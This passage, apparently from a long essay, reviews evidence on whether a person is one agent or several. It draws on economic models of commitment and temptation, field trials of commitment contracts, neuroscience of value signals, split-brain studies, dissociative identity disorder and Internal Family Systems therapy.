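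The woman and the committee nevertheless behave differently the next day. If the offer is still there, she has learned that it is probably the durable kind, and she now gives it a 76% chance of lasting another day. Waiting for the 14 is worth 0.76 × 14 = 10.6, so she sticks to her plan, while the committee takes the 10. An experimenter who asks both questions on a single day can't tell them apart and has to ask again the next day.

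Averaging participants' answers can also mislead researchers. If one participant has a discount factor of 0.9 and another 0.5, the average shows a present bias that neither has.

### One chooser who finds temptation costly

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, explain commitment without any change of preference. In their model a person has preferences over menus as well as over meals. In the morning she chooses a restaurant, and at lunch she picks a dish from its menu. A menu A is worth

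U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

where u ranks the dishes as she would if she could commit to one, and v measures how tempting each dish is. At lunch she picks the dish with the highest u + v. The gap between the v of the most tempting dish and the v of the dish she picks is the cost of self-control.

Suppose a vegetarian dish has u = 10 and v = 0, and a hamburger has u = 4 and v = 4. At a restaurant that serves both, she picks the vegetarian dish because its u + v is 10 and the hamburger's is 8, but the menu is worth 10 − 4 = 6 to her. A menu with just the vegetarian dish is worth 10, and one with just the hamburger is worth 8 − 4 = 4. So she prefers the restaurant that serves only the vegetarian dish, even though she would resist the hamburger at the other one. If a stronger craving raises the hamburger's v to 7, its u + v rises to 11 and she gives in.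 The mixed menu is then worth 11 − 7 = 4, the same as a menu with just the hamburger.

Preferences over menus have this form exactly when they satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity, independence and Set Betweenness. Set Betweenness requires that if she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, the combined menu is no better than A and no worse than B. An ordinary expected utility maximiser would find the combined menu as good as A, because she cares only about the best dish on a menu. Gul and Pesendorfer admit that real temptation may break the axiom, for instance if many desserts together tempt her more than any one of them does.

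The formula represents a single stable preference, though someone could call its two utility functions, u and v, two selves. In that preference, v represents the strength of a craving rather than a separate agent. At lunch she still agrees with her morning judgment about which restaurant was better.

### What the models predict about commitment

In Strotz's model, a person is a series of daily selves, and she will pay to remove an option only if she expects that she would otherwise choose it. Gul and Pesendorfer's chooser will also pay to remove a hamburger she knows she would resist, because resisting lowers her utility. An experimenter could test for this difference by offering restrictions to people with a reliable record of resisting. The result wouldn't show whether a person is one agent or several, however, because Fudenberg and Levine's long-run self also loses utility by resisting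 and would pay to avoid it. If that loss rises in proportion to the temptation, their model satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms.

When a temptation is too hard to resist, Gul and Pesendorfer's single chooser behaves just like Strotz's series of selves. The two accounts then differ only in what they imply about the person's welfare. Removing the tempting option makes a single chooser clearly better off, but it never clearly benefits a person made up of several selves, because the self who wanted the option loses.

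Attempts to undo a commitment would be more revealing. Schelling's wayward self should look for a way around it, as an addict does, and Shefrin and Thaler note that almost any external rule can be beaten at some price. For example, a saver who has locked up his income in an annuity can still borrow. If he hunted for lenders he had never used before, his wish to spend would begin to look like a sub-agent with a goal. If the wish faded once the money was out of reach, a craving would be enough to explain it. Accepting an unexpected offer of a hamburger is weak evidence, because a new offer is a new temptation in all these theories.

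### What people do when someone offers them a commitment

In a trial published in 2006 as *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered a locked savings account to 710 randomly chosen clients of a Philippine bank. Clients could not withdraw money until they reached a date or savings total they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, yet 202 clients (28%) opened one. After a year, average balances had risen by 81 percentage points more among clients offered the account than in the control group. Women who answered hypothetical questions more patiently when both rewards were in the future than when one was immediate were more likely to accept, as theories of present bias predict.

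Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tried a harsher contract on smokers in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010). Smokers deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine, and those who failed lost their deposit to charity. Only 11% of the smokers offered the contract signed it, but everyone offered it, taken as a group, was 3 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group. The difference persisted in a surprise test at twelve months.

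In both trials most people declined. Some may have had no problem with self-control, some may have had one without recognizing it, and others may have wanted to keep the money available for emergencies. We therefore can't tell from these refusals which theory is right.

In *Working over Time* (2015), Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger measured present bias and the demand for commitment in the same people. Participants divided tedious tasks, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between two dates, once in advance and again on the first date. The second time, they assigned about 9% less work to the first date than they had planned. The estimated β, which is 1 for a fully consistent person, was about 0.9 for work and 0.97 for money. This difference makes sense because people don't have to spend money on the day they get it, whereas effort is unpleasant immediately.

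When commitment was free, 59% of the participants chose to be bound by their earlier plan, and those whose work choices showed present bias were more likely to do so. But only about one in ten would pay even 25 cents for it. Either most people gain very little from commitment, or many of those who accepted it when it was free didn't care much either way.

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, give reason to suspect such arbitrary choices elsewhere. In a gym attendance experiment, they offered 1,248 people contracts that penalised anyone who missed a target and paid nothing extra for success. Many people signed up to go more often, and they did exercise more. However, about half of them also accepted a contract to go less often.

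If a person were two selves taking turns, as a follower of Schelling might say, one wanting to exercise and the other to stay at home, the self in control should not sign opposite contracts. Carrera and colleagues attribute much of the demand for the contracts to noise in how people value them and to mistaken beliefs. Whether people took up a contract had little to do with how inconsistent their choices over time were, or how inconsistent they thought those choices were. When the researchers made people more aware of their own inconsistency, demand fell. We'd expect it to rise if people bought the contracts mainly to control a self they knew was weak, though someone who realises that she will probably miss the target anyway has a good reason not to risk the penalty.

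*When Commitment Fails* describes a field experiment in which people on low incomes could open an account with regular instalments and choose their own penalty for missing them. Average savings rose a great deal, but 55% of the clients defaulted and lost money. They may have set the penalties too low to overcome their self-control problems. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, the long-run self knows exactly what each short-run self will do, so it would not make this mistake. The defaulters must have either misjudged themselves or suffered income shocks they couldn't foresee.

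Some apparent impatience may also come from the difficulty of the questions. In *Complexity and Time* (2025), Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea applied the idea behind Oprea's riskless mirrors to delay. They asked people to value payments that arrived immediately but shrank by a fixed percentage several times over. The answers showed the same hyperbolic pattern as answers about delayed money, and people who made larger errors in these problems also tended to look more impatient about real delays. Faulty arithmetic may therefore explain much of the hyperbolic discounting in laboratory studies of money, without a second self or a craving. The results on effort are harder to explain this way, because Augenblick and his colleagues asked participants the same kind of question in advance and on the day of the work, and it was no more difficult the second time.

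## Value signals and decision systems in the brain

Several theories of self-control predict the same choices, although a person has one set of preferences in some and several in others. Brain recordings might distinguish between these theories. If the brain computes one value for each option, the activity of some neurons should track that value whatever the option is. If different systems value the same option differently and compete for control, there should be several conflicting value signals.

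### The juice experiment

The best-known evidence for a single value comes from Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*. They recorded from 931 neurons in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while the monkeys chose between juices. In the task, as described in *Neuronal Encoding of Subjective Value in Dorsal and Ventral Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Cai and Padoa-Schioppa, 2012), a monkey looks at the centre of a screen and a group of coloured squares appears on each side. The colour stands for a type of juice and the number of squares for the number of drops. After a second or two the monkey looks towards one group and receives that juice.

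The researchers can infer an exchange rate by varying the amounts. In an example from Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007), a monkey that generally prefers grape juice to apple takes the grape juice half the time when offered one unit of grape or three of apple, so one unit of grape is worth three of apple to that monkey. The rate differs between juices and between sessions, and it was 4.1 in one session of the 2006 experiment.

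With a rate of three, we can put every offer on one scale, measured in units of apple juice:

| Offer | Value of the grape | Value of the apple | Usual choice | Chosen value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape or 2 apple | 3 | 2 | Grape | 3 |
| 1 grape or 4 apple | 3 | 4 | Apple | 4 |
| 2 grape or 4 apple | 6 | 4 | Grape | 6 |

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found three types of cell. Offer value cells followed the value of one particular juice, as in the second or third column. Chosen value cells followed the value of whichever juice the monkey took, as in the last column. Taste cells registered only which juice it took. The cells' activity did not depend on which side of the screen the juice appeared on or which way the monkey moved its eyes.

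Only a minority of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex track value. In the neighbouring anterior cingulate cortex, Cai and Padoa-Schioppa found that 38% of cells in one part and 30% in another responded differently to different offers. Those cells tracked which juice the monkey chose and the value of that juice, but not the values of the separate offers. They also did so later than cells in the orbitofrontal cortex. Cai and Padoa-Schioppa infer that the brain has already compared the offers by the time the signal reaches the anterior cingulate cortex.

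A utility function must give apple juice the same value whatever the alternative is. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, reported that an offer value cell that tracks apple juice responds the same way whether the alternative is grape juice or water. Anyone who always follows such signals will have transitive preferences. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, cite a study in which patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex made circular choices between foods more often than healthy people did. So circular choices may come from damage to a single valuation system.

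### A common currency in people

Researchers can rarely record from single neurons in people, so they mostly use scanners that measure blood oxygen, which rises where neurons are active. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013) combined 206 studies of this kind in *The valuation system*. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (low in the middle of the frontal lobes) and the ventral striatum (deep in the brain), activity mostly went up with value, for money as well as for food and drink. In some other regions, activity went up with value in some studies and down in others, perhaps because these regions respond to anything important, good or bad.

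A later meta-analysis, *Economic value in the brain*, covered 24 studies in which 731 participants bid for goods under auction rules that gave them no reason to misstate what they would pay. Activity in the left ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with their bids. These results support the common-currency hypothesis, which holds that the brain converts very different goods to a single scale before comparing them. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* questions the hypothesis, but describes a study in which activity in this area tracked the rate at which people exchanged money for views of attractive faces.

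If the hypothesis is right, the brain has the common unit that was missing when we tried to add up a person's scores for pay, interest and location. But activity in the same place isn't enough to prove it. A scanner averages over many neurons, and money and food might activate different neurons side by side. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* gives another reason for doubt. A better reward also attracts more attention, so an experiment that uses only rewards can't separate value from salience. Including punishments helps, because a painful shock is highly salient but has low value.

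### The case against value signals

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain doesn't normally compute values, meaning numbers on a single scale for all goods that show how much each is worth and not only how it ranks. They accept that the brain can work out such numbers when it needs to. But choosing between an orange and a car rarely requires a precise valuation of either, and people can use shortcuts such as comparing flats on rent alone.

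One of Hayden and Niv's objections is that a neuron may respond to what an option is instead of what it is worth. Suppose an experiment uses three juices and a neuron responds to each with a different strength, in no particular order. Of the six possible orders, one rises steadily with value and one falls steadily, so a third of such neurons would appear to track value by chance. Hayden and Niv note that some neurons in the region do rise with value, some fall, and most show no relation to it. This objection is weaker against experiments that vary the amount of each juice as well as its type, because a neuron that responds only to the type of juice would not change its response with the amount.

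Hayden and Niv also point to an earlier finding by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz that neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv think such neurons encode which option the animal prefers, which would mean it has already compared the options. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai had explained the finding by range adaptation, in which a neuron spreads its limited range of firing rates over the values on offer. One drop might produce ten spikes a second when offers go up to two drops, but only two spikes a second when they go up to ten. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that full adaptation takes at least 10 to 20 trials. This delay favours their explanation, because a signal of preference should change as soon as the alternative does. Still, nobody could work out a reward's value from such a neuron's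 firing rate without knowing what else had been on offer recently.

Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons represent value, two pictures that each promise 0.1 ml of juice should together produce the same response as a different picture that promises 0.2 ml. They knew of no experiment that had tried this. They would also like to see the signal stay constant when preferences change for reasons unrelated to value, such as repeated exposure to an option. They acknowledge that this second test is harder to interpret, because researchers infer value from preference and so cannot independently establish that the value stayed the same.

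Their alternative is that animals learn directly what to do. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner can raise its tendency to repeat an action when the result is better than usual and lower it when the result is worse. It may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always gets three drops, but its tendencies don't record that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

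An experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues is consistent with this. People learned which of two options brought rewards more often and, separately, which of two others brought punishments less often. Later they tended to choose the punishing option that had been the better one in its pair over the rewarding option that had been the worse one in its pair, even though the rewarding option had the higher value.

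Supporters of value signals have responded mainly by interfering with the neurons. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020) reports that electrically stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex changes what monkeys choose. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020), Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues silenced a corresponding area in mice. The rate at which the mice exchanged one juice for another then shifted erratically, and their choices became more variable.

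But in rats, silencing a neighbouring part of the region did not affect choices, according to *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, add that animals don't need the region when they have experienced the values directly, and suggest that it represents the structure of a task. The stimulation results show that activity in the region affects choice, but that activity may not be a value in Hayden and Niv's sense, since disturbing a record of which juice is which could also disrupt choices.

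If Hayden and Niv are right, the brain may have no utility function even when one fits a person's behaviour. This wouldn't support describing the person as several agents, because an animal that learns what to do without computing values can still be a single learner.

### Money now and money later

McClure, Laibson and colleagues (2004), in *Separate neural systems value immediate and delayed monetary rewards*, looked for two systems behind present bias. Fourteen people in a brain scanner chose between smaller, earlier gift certificates and larger ones that came up to six weeks later. Parts of the limbic system, which is involved in emotion and reward, were more active when one of the certificates was available immediately. The lateral prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex were equally active at all delays. People tended to choose the later reward when these two areas were more active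 relative to the limbic areas.

McClure and colleagues connected the two systems with the two factors in quasi-hyperbolic discounting. If we divide that formula by β, which doesn't affect any choice, we can write it as

U/β = (1/β − 1)u(c₀) + [u(c₀) + δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + …].

The part in square brackets is a patient valuation of all rewards, and the first term is a bonus for immediate ones. With β = 0.7 the bonus is 43%, so 100 now is valued at 143 and is preferred to 120 tomorrow. On this account, the limbic areas supply the bonus and the other areas supply the patient valuation. Jonathan Cohen, one of the researchers, told Harvard Gazette (2004) that "we are rarely of one mind".

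In 2007 Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher challenged this interpretation in *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice*. Ten people chose between $20 now and larger sums at delays of up to six months. Kable and Glimcher used each person's choices to estimate how steeply that person discounted delayed money, and found brain activity that followed the resulting values in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex. These areas overlap with those that McClure and colleagues had linked to immediate rewards. Because the immediate option was always $20, changes in this activity from trial to trial had to come from the delayed option. If the activity came from a short-sighted system, it should have fallen with delay faster than the person's choices implied, but it fell at about the same rate.

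A single value signal can also explain the 2004 result. Suppose a person values an amount A after D weeks at A/(1 + D/2). The pair "$20 now or $30 in two weeks" is worth 20 + 15 = 35 in total, while "$20 in two weeks or $30 in four weeks" is worth 10 + 10 = 20. A brain region that responded to the total value on offer would be more active for the first pair, even if it treated immediate and delayed rewards alike.

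In *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (2007), McClure, Ericson and colleagues repeated the experiment with thirsty people, using sips of juice or water and delays of minutes. The limbic areas again responded more when a drink was available at once. When the researchers postponed every drink by ten minutes, the difference disappeared. A single hyperbolic signal predicts a similar pattern, so the result isn't clear evidence of a special response to immediacy. With a discount rate of 0.2 per minute, a drink loses 67% of its full value over the first ten minutes of delay and only another 13% over the next ten, a drop that could easily be too small for a scanner to detect.

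Kable and Glimcher's account of the limbic signal is now the better supported one, since the meta-analyses find the same areas tracking many kinds of value. But other areas affect how a person acts on that value. In 2010 Bernd Figner and colleagues disrupted the left lateral prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses. People then chose immediate rewards more often, although their ratings of how attractive the rewards were did not change. In 2009 Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel found that when dieters controlled themselves, a nearby area seemed to adjust the value signal to reflect health as well as taste. These results fit Fudenberg and Levine's suggestion that one self may contain two interacting subsystems.

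### Habits, plans and reflexes

Researchers who study learning divide control of behaviour differently, by how the brain reaches a decision. A habitual (or model-free) system repeats actions that have worked before, without a model of why they worked. A planning (or model-based) system uses a model of the world to predict the result of each action, and chooses the action with the best one. A reflexive (or Pavlovian) system triggers built-in responses, such as approaching food and backing away from danger.

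These systems can lead to different actions. After enough practice, a rat may keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, out of a habit that doesn't adjust to the change. In an experiment that Wayne Hershberger published in 1986, chicks mostly kept chasing a bowl of food that moved away twice as fast as they ran towards it, even though it came to them if they ran away.

In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced a two-step task to separate habits from plans in people. A participant first picks option A or B. Option A leads to a blue room 70% of the time and a green room 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. Each room offers further options that may pay money, and the chances of payment drift slowly, so the participant has to keep learning.

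Suppose someone picks A, lands in the green room, which is the rarer result, and wins. A habitual learner becomes more likely to pick A again, because A was followed by a win. A planner realises that the green room has become more attractive and that B is the better way to reach it. If her estimate of the chance of winning there rises from 50% to 60% and the blue room stays at 50%, A now gives 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 53% and B gives 57%. The two systems predict the following first choices on the next round:

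| Last round | Habit | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Usual room, win | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare room, win | Repeat | Switch |
| Usual room, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Rare room, no win | Switch | Repeat |

Daw and colleagues found signs of both habit and planning. People were more likely to repeat a choice after a win, as habit predicts, but the effect depended on whether the choice had led to its usual room, as planning predicts. This mixture need not mean that two systems are at work. In a 2020 study by Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare, participants who received fuller instructions made choices that looked almost entirely like planning. Some of the apparent habit in earlier studies may have come from people who planned with a mistaken idea of the task.

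The two-way division between habit and planning may also be too simple, as Collins and Cockburn (2020) argue in *Beyond simple dichotomies in reinforcement learning*. *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* compared rats and people with simulated learners in a maze whose barriers moved. The simulated habitual learners got stuck near a blocked route, while the planners generally found better ones. A third kind stored which places usually follow which, without searching ahead step by step. It first made the same errors as the habitual learners but adapted faster, and both rats and people resembled it most. There seems to be a range of methods between habit and planning that one learner could use.

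Luke Muehlhauser used the three-way division in a LessWrong post, *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (2012). He suggested that people might violate the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms because three systems value options differently and all contribute to choice. He also raised the possibility that people would reject two of the systems on reflection, and that the third, the planning system, has something like a utility function. He was interested in which human values an AI should serve.

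The lottery experiments cast doubt on Muehlhauser's suggestion. People read the prizes and probabilities and usually have no habits to fall back on, yet they still violate independence. A planner can correctly predict the results of every action and still weight the probabilities as prospect theory describes, so planning doesn't guarantee that a person's goals fit a utility function. His proposal also depends on which system people would endorse, which brain recordings can't show.

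### A separate learner for each need

In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), Zack Dulberg and colleagues asked why having several systems with different goals might be useful. They simulated creatures that had to keep several internal quantities, such as food and water, near a target while moving around a grid. Some creatures had a single neural network that learned to maximise an overall score. Others had a separate network, or module, for each need. Each module estimated how good every move was for its own need, and the creature made the move with the highest total across modules.

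The modular creatures did much better at keeping their needs met in a changing world, and they coped better as the number of needs grew. Dulberg and colleagues give two reasons. When a need has gone unmet for a while, its module pulls the creature away from its usual places, so the creature explores without a separate instruction. Each module also has less to learn. For example, five needs with four levels each can combine in 4⁵ = 1,024 ways, all of which a single network has to handle, while five modules together handle only 20 levels.

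This is a reason evolution might favour separate systems, and Dulberg and colleagues suggest that it may explain why people describe themselves as having multiple selves. But the researchers built the modules into the creatures, so the simulation can't show that people have any. The comparison also depends on the choice of single learner, because one that kept a separate record for each need, instead of one overall score, might have many of the same advantages.

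*Reward Bases*, which Beren Millidge and colleagues published in 2024, describes such a learner. It stores how much of each kind of reward to expect and weights these values by current needs:

V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

where V₁ might be the expected food, V₂ the expected water, and m₁ and m₂ how much the animal needs each. If one place offers 4 units of food and 1 of water and another offers the reverse, a hungry animal with weights of 1 and 0.1 values them at 4.1 and 1.4. When it becomes thirsty and the weights change places, so do the values, and it doesn't have to learn anything new. The researchers reanalysed recordings from one monkey's dopamine neurons, which help animals learn from rewards, and found that some responded more to signs of food and others to signs of drink. One monkey is very little evidence, and neurons that specialise in food or drink would suit either a single learner with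 several records or several learners.

### From several systems to several agents

The habitual system isn't a full sub-agent, because it doesn't look for new means when the old ones fail, and neither does the reflex that kept the chicks running after their food. An offer value cell for apple juice doesn't try to obtain apple juice, and nobody has shown that the limbic areas look for another source of quick rewards when the first is gone. The planning system does find new means, so a person with one planner, some habits and some reflexes contains at most one full sub-agent.

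Dulberg's modules come closer to being separate agents. Each has its own goal and can learn new ways to reach it. But their estimates are added together, as in Harsanyi's theorem, so the creature has a single ranking of its possible moves at any moment. The modules also cannot exaggerate their estimates or bargain with one another.

The philosopher Luke Roelofs, in *You are both one self and many selves*, distinguishes between the personas that emerge from mental processes and the substrate that produces them. Roelofs argues that several personas can conflict while sharing a single substrate. This makes it harder to infer from the brain how many agents a person is, since one brain could support several agents and two anatomically separate systems could serve a single agent.

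More direct evidence would come from testing whether a person uses the same planner for two goals. Suppose she learns one route to food and another to water, and an experimenter blocks both. If she finds a way round each barrier, she may have used one planner and one map for both needs. We would have reason to suspect two planners if she knew a short cut when looking for food but could not use that knowledge when looking for water. It is hard to confine knowledge to one part of an intact brain, but experimenters can sometimes confine it to one hemisphere in patients whose surgeons have cut the main connection between the two.

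## Split-brain patients, therapy reports and inner conflict

The corpus callosum is the largest bundle of fibres connecting the brain's two hemispheres. Surgeons sometimes cut it in people with severe epilepsy to stop seizures spreading between them. An experimenter can then give information to one hemisphere and largely keep it from the other. This makes these "split-brain" patients good subjects for studying whether one person can contain two planners with different goals.

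### The operation and the classic experiments

Schechter (2018) recounts in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* that the first split-brain operations, around 1940, seemed to have almost no effect on behaviour, perhaps because the surgeon hadn't cut all the fibres. But Andrew Akelaitis, the neurologist who examined the patients, noticed "an apparent conflict between the desired act and the actually performed act".

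Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga found much larger effects in the 1960s by testing one hemisphere at a time. Each hemisphere controls the opposite hand and receives what appears on the opposite side of the point a person is looking at. In most people, the left hemisphere also controls speech. When a picture appeared on the left, patients said they had seen nothing, yet they could pick out the matching object with their left hand. One patient, Joe, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on the left, and couldn't explain why. Touch gives similar results. Michael Miller, who studies a new group of patients, told UC Santa Barbara that a patient holding a comb in their left hand can't name it but will run it through their hair when asked to use it.

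*An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* describes split-brain patients who know what they want to wear while one hand reaches for something else. The patients complain of a disobedient limb and don't report a second personality, but this is weak evidence against a second agent because the complaint comes from the hemisphere that can speak. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) add in *Split-Brain* that patients behave ordinarily in daily life and feel unchanged, and that the conflict between the hands may occur mainly soon after surgery. They doubt that a conscious right hemisphere would have gone unnoticed for so long.

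### Divided perception and unified responses

In *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017), Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the classic account with tests of two patients. As expected, the patients couldn't compare two pictures shown on opposite sides of their view. But they could report the presence of a single stimulus anywhere in view, and they recognised its location, orientation and identity well above chance. It made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or aloud, even when they were confident.

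One patient was better at matching pictures to one another when they appeared on the left, and at matching pictures to words when they appeared on the right. The right hand matched pictures on the left as well as the left hand did, though it should have done badly if each hemisphere controlled only the opposite hand and responded only to pictures on that hand's side. Pinto and colleagues concluded that split-brain surgery divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

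*Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) offered other explanations. Deeper parts of the brain, which the surgeon leaves intact, may pass on rough information about where something is. Either hemisphere can also control simple pointing with either hand. And patients who had their operations many years earlier may have learned to pass cues between the hemispheres through tiny movements of the eyes or face (cross-cueing). A patient called L.B. could name digits from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but larger digits took him longer. He explained that he counted silently until one number "stood out". Volz and colleagues criticized Pinto's team for not reporting response times for the experiments with spoken answers, where delays could have revealed cross-cueing.

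Another patient, J.W., saw "hot" on one side and "dog" on the other. His left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never a hot dog. So information from both hemispheres can guide the same hand without coming together in one thought.

Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, found the classic pattern in three new German patients. They touched one patient, T.J., on a finger and asked her to show the place with her thumb. She was right all 26 times when she used the same hand, but only 4 times out of 30 when she had to show the corresponding place on the other hand. Guessing would have given her 7 or 8 correct answers. When she held an object in her left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing.

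Most of the other tests were very short. The patient N.R. named three of five objects in his left hand, and the researchers counted this as a failure because it wasn't significantly better than guessing (p = 0.058). He also followed spoken instructions about as well with his left hand as with his right. These results show that information often fails to cross between the hemispheres, but five trials are too few to show that none crosses.

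The two sides still disagreed at a conference in March 2026. According to the programme, the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), Edward de Haan defended the 2017 results, while Miller reported that some of the German patients had shown no sign of unified control when they did a computerised version of Pinto's task with eye tracking. Pinto, Villa and colleagues had argued in *Visual integration across fixation* (2023) that only automatic processes are split and conscious ones remain unified.

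Time since surgery might explain part of the disagreement. Bekir's three patients with complete cuts were tested between six months and three years after their operations, whereas Pinto's patients had many years to adapt. If cross-cueing or slow reorganisation explains the unified responses of Pinto's patients, Bekir's patients should begin to show them too.

### Does each hemisphere want something different?

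Most of these experiments measure what a patient perceives and can report. A patient could have two separate streams of perception and still have a single set of preferences.

The closest thing to evidence of two sets of preferences comes from a patient called P.S. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A divided mind*, describe him as the first split-brain patient with extensive language in both hemispheres. When they asked his right hemisphere about his ideal job, his left hand spelled "automobile race" with letter tiles. In speech, he said he wanted to be a draughtsman. But many young people are attracted to two careers, and someone with an intact brain might also give different answers on different occasions. To distinguish two sets of preferences from random variation in answers, an experimenter would have to give each hemisphere the same choices many times and find a stable difference.

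De Haan and colleagues propose a related test. A patient would choose one of four options and signal the choice by imagining something specific, and a scanner would read each hemisphere's answer separately. Two hemispheres choosing independently and at random would agree only a quarter of the time. Unrelated answers would be good evidence that each hemisphere makes its own decisions, but they wouldn't show that the hemispheres have different goals, since two people with identical tastes can also pick different random numbers. Agreement would be hard to interpret if the patient cared about the options. Hemispheres that have shared a life for decades probably like the same food, so both could choose fish independently.

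A full sub-agent would also look for new means when the old ones fail, and cross-cueing resembles this. In one experiment, Donald and Valerie MacKay showed a digit to Joe's right hemisphere. He guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down until he named the right digit. If two agents were at work, they found a way round the missing fibres, but they shared the goal of answering the experimenter's question. The reports of conflicting hands describe opposition, but give no sign that the unruly hand tries another way to get the shirt if someone removes it. Nobody seems to have observed both opposition and a search for new means in the same behaviour.

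Schechter argues for two agents on other grounds. She thinks each hemisphere supports its own thinking and intentional action. But she also thinks the patient is still one person, partly because neither agent can distinguish itself from the other.

Even if she is right, it doesn't follow that people with intact brains contain two agents. Bekir and colleagues also tested a patient, B.T., whose surgeon had spared about a centimetre of the corpus callosum. B.T. performed equally well whether or not a task required information to cross between the hemispheres. If so few fibres are enough to make a brain work as a unit, a fully split brain may contain two agents because of the operation, rather than because, as the physician Arthur Wigan claimed in 1844, everyone has two minds, one for each hemisphere.

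### Identities that share memories

People with dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, seem to switch between identities, and in one identity they often can't recall what happened in another. This amnesia is one of the main reasons for regarding the identities as separate, so researchers have tested whether the missing memories are really inaccessible.

Rafaele Huntjens and colleagues describe one way to test whether memories transfer between identities in *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder* (2012). A patient learns a list of words, switches to an identity that reports no memory of learning it, and then learns a second list. Words already in memory normally interfere with learning similar ones, so if the second identity had no access to the first list, there should be no interference. Experiments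 of this kind have found interference. Huntjens and colleagues then used details from patients' own lives. Patients were slower to reject details that only their other identity claimed to know than to reject unfamiliar words, which suggests that they recognised the details. Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues (2021), in *Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory*, note that earlier research also pointed to memory transfer, although amnesia is a core criterion for the diagnosis.

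The patients need not be lying. A memory can slow someone's responses even when the person can't recall it, and a patient may sincerely believe that it belongs to somebody else. But the results remove one argument for separate agents, because the identities seem to share a store of information.

Identities that share memories could still have separate goals, just as two flatmates can read the same noticeboard and want different things. To find out whether the identities are agents, researchers would have to study their choices. They could give a patient money to save while she is in one identity, then see whether she tries to get at it in another, and whether she looks for a new way when the first one fails. If she did, the identities would be competing, and shared memory would let each use what the other had learned.

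### Talking to parts in therapy

Therapists who use Internal Family Systems (IFS) assume that everyone has parts, not only people with a dissociative disorder. Richard Schwartz, a family therapist, developed the method in the 1980s. He says that "exiles" carry painful memories, "protectors" keep those memories out of awareness, and a calm, compassionate "Self" can listen to all the parts. A client who drinks might ask the part that wants a drink what it fears would happen if she stopped. The aim is to relieve the exile's distress so that the protector no longer needs to act.

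Few controlled trials have tested IFS. In 2013, Nancy Shadick and colleagues reported a trial that randomly assigned 79 rheumatoid arthritis patients to nine months of IFS-based therapy or to education about the disease. The therapy group ended with less pain and better physical function. A year later, they still reported less joint pain and fewer depressive symptoms than the education group, but neither their anxiety nor the disease itself showed lasting improvement. The therapy group had also received much more personal attention. In a smaller trial, Shelley Haddock and colleagues compared IFS with established treatments in fewer than 40 depressed women at university. Both groups improved, and the difference between them wasn't significant.

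Research on trauma is at an earlier stage. Ally, Tobiasz-Veltz and colleagues (2025), in *A pilot study of an online group-based Internal Family Systems intervention*, treated ten adults with both post-traumatic stress disorder and a substance use disorder. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many patients would have improved without the treatment.

Even a large, successful trial wouldn't show that the parts exist. In *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems*, Ally, Tobiasz Veltz and colleagues (2026) studied how the therapy might work in 30 trauma patients, focusing on compassion, self-judgment and shame. A person can become kinder to herself by imagining a frightened protector, even if no such part exists. Researchers could compare standard IFS with a version in which therapists ask the same questions about "feelings" instead of "parts". If the standard version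 worked better, that would show that talking about parts is useful, but it could be useful even if the parts are fictional.

Clients' descriptions of their parts also leave open whether a person is several agents, because a therapist who asks a client to find a part and speak to it is likely to hear about one. The descriptions would be better evidence if clients who had never heard of the theory described the same kinds of parts, or if a part's stated goal predicted what the client did outside the therapist's office.

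### Sotala's protectors and bids

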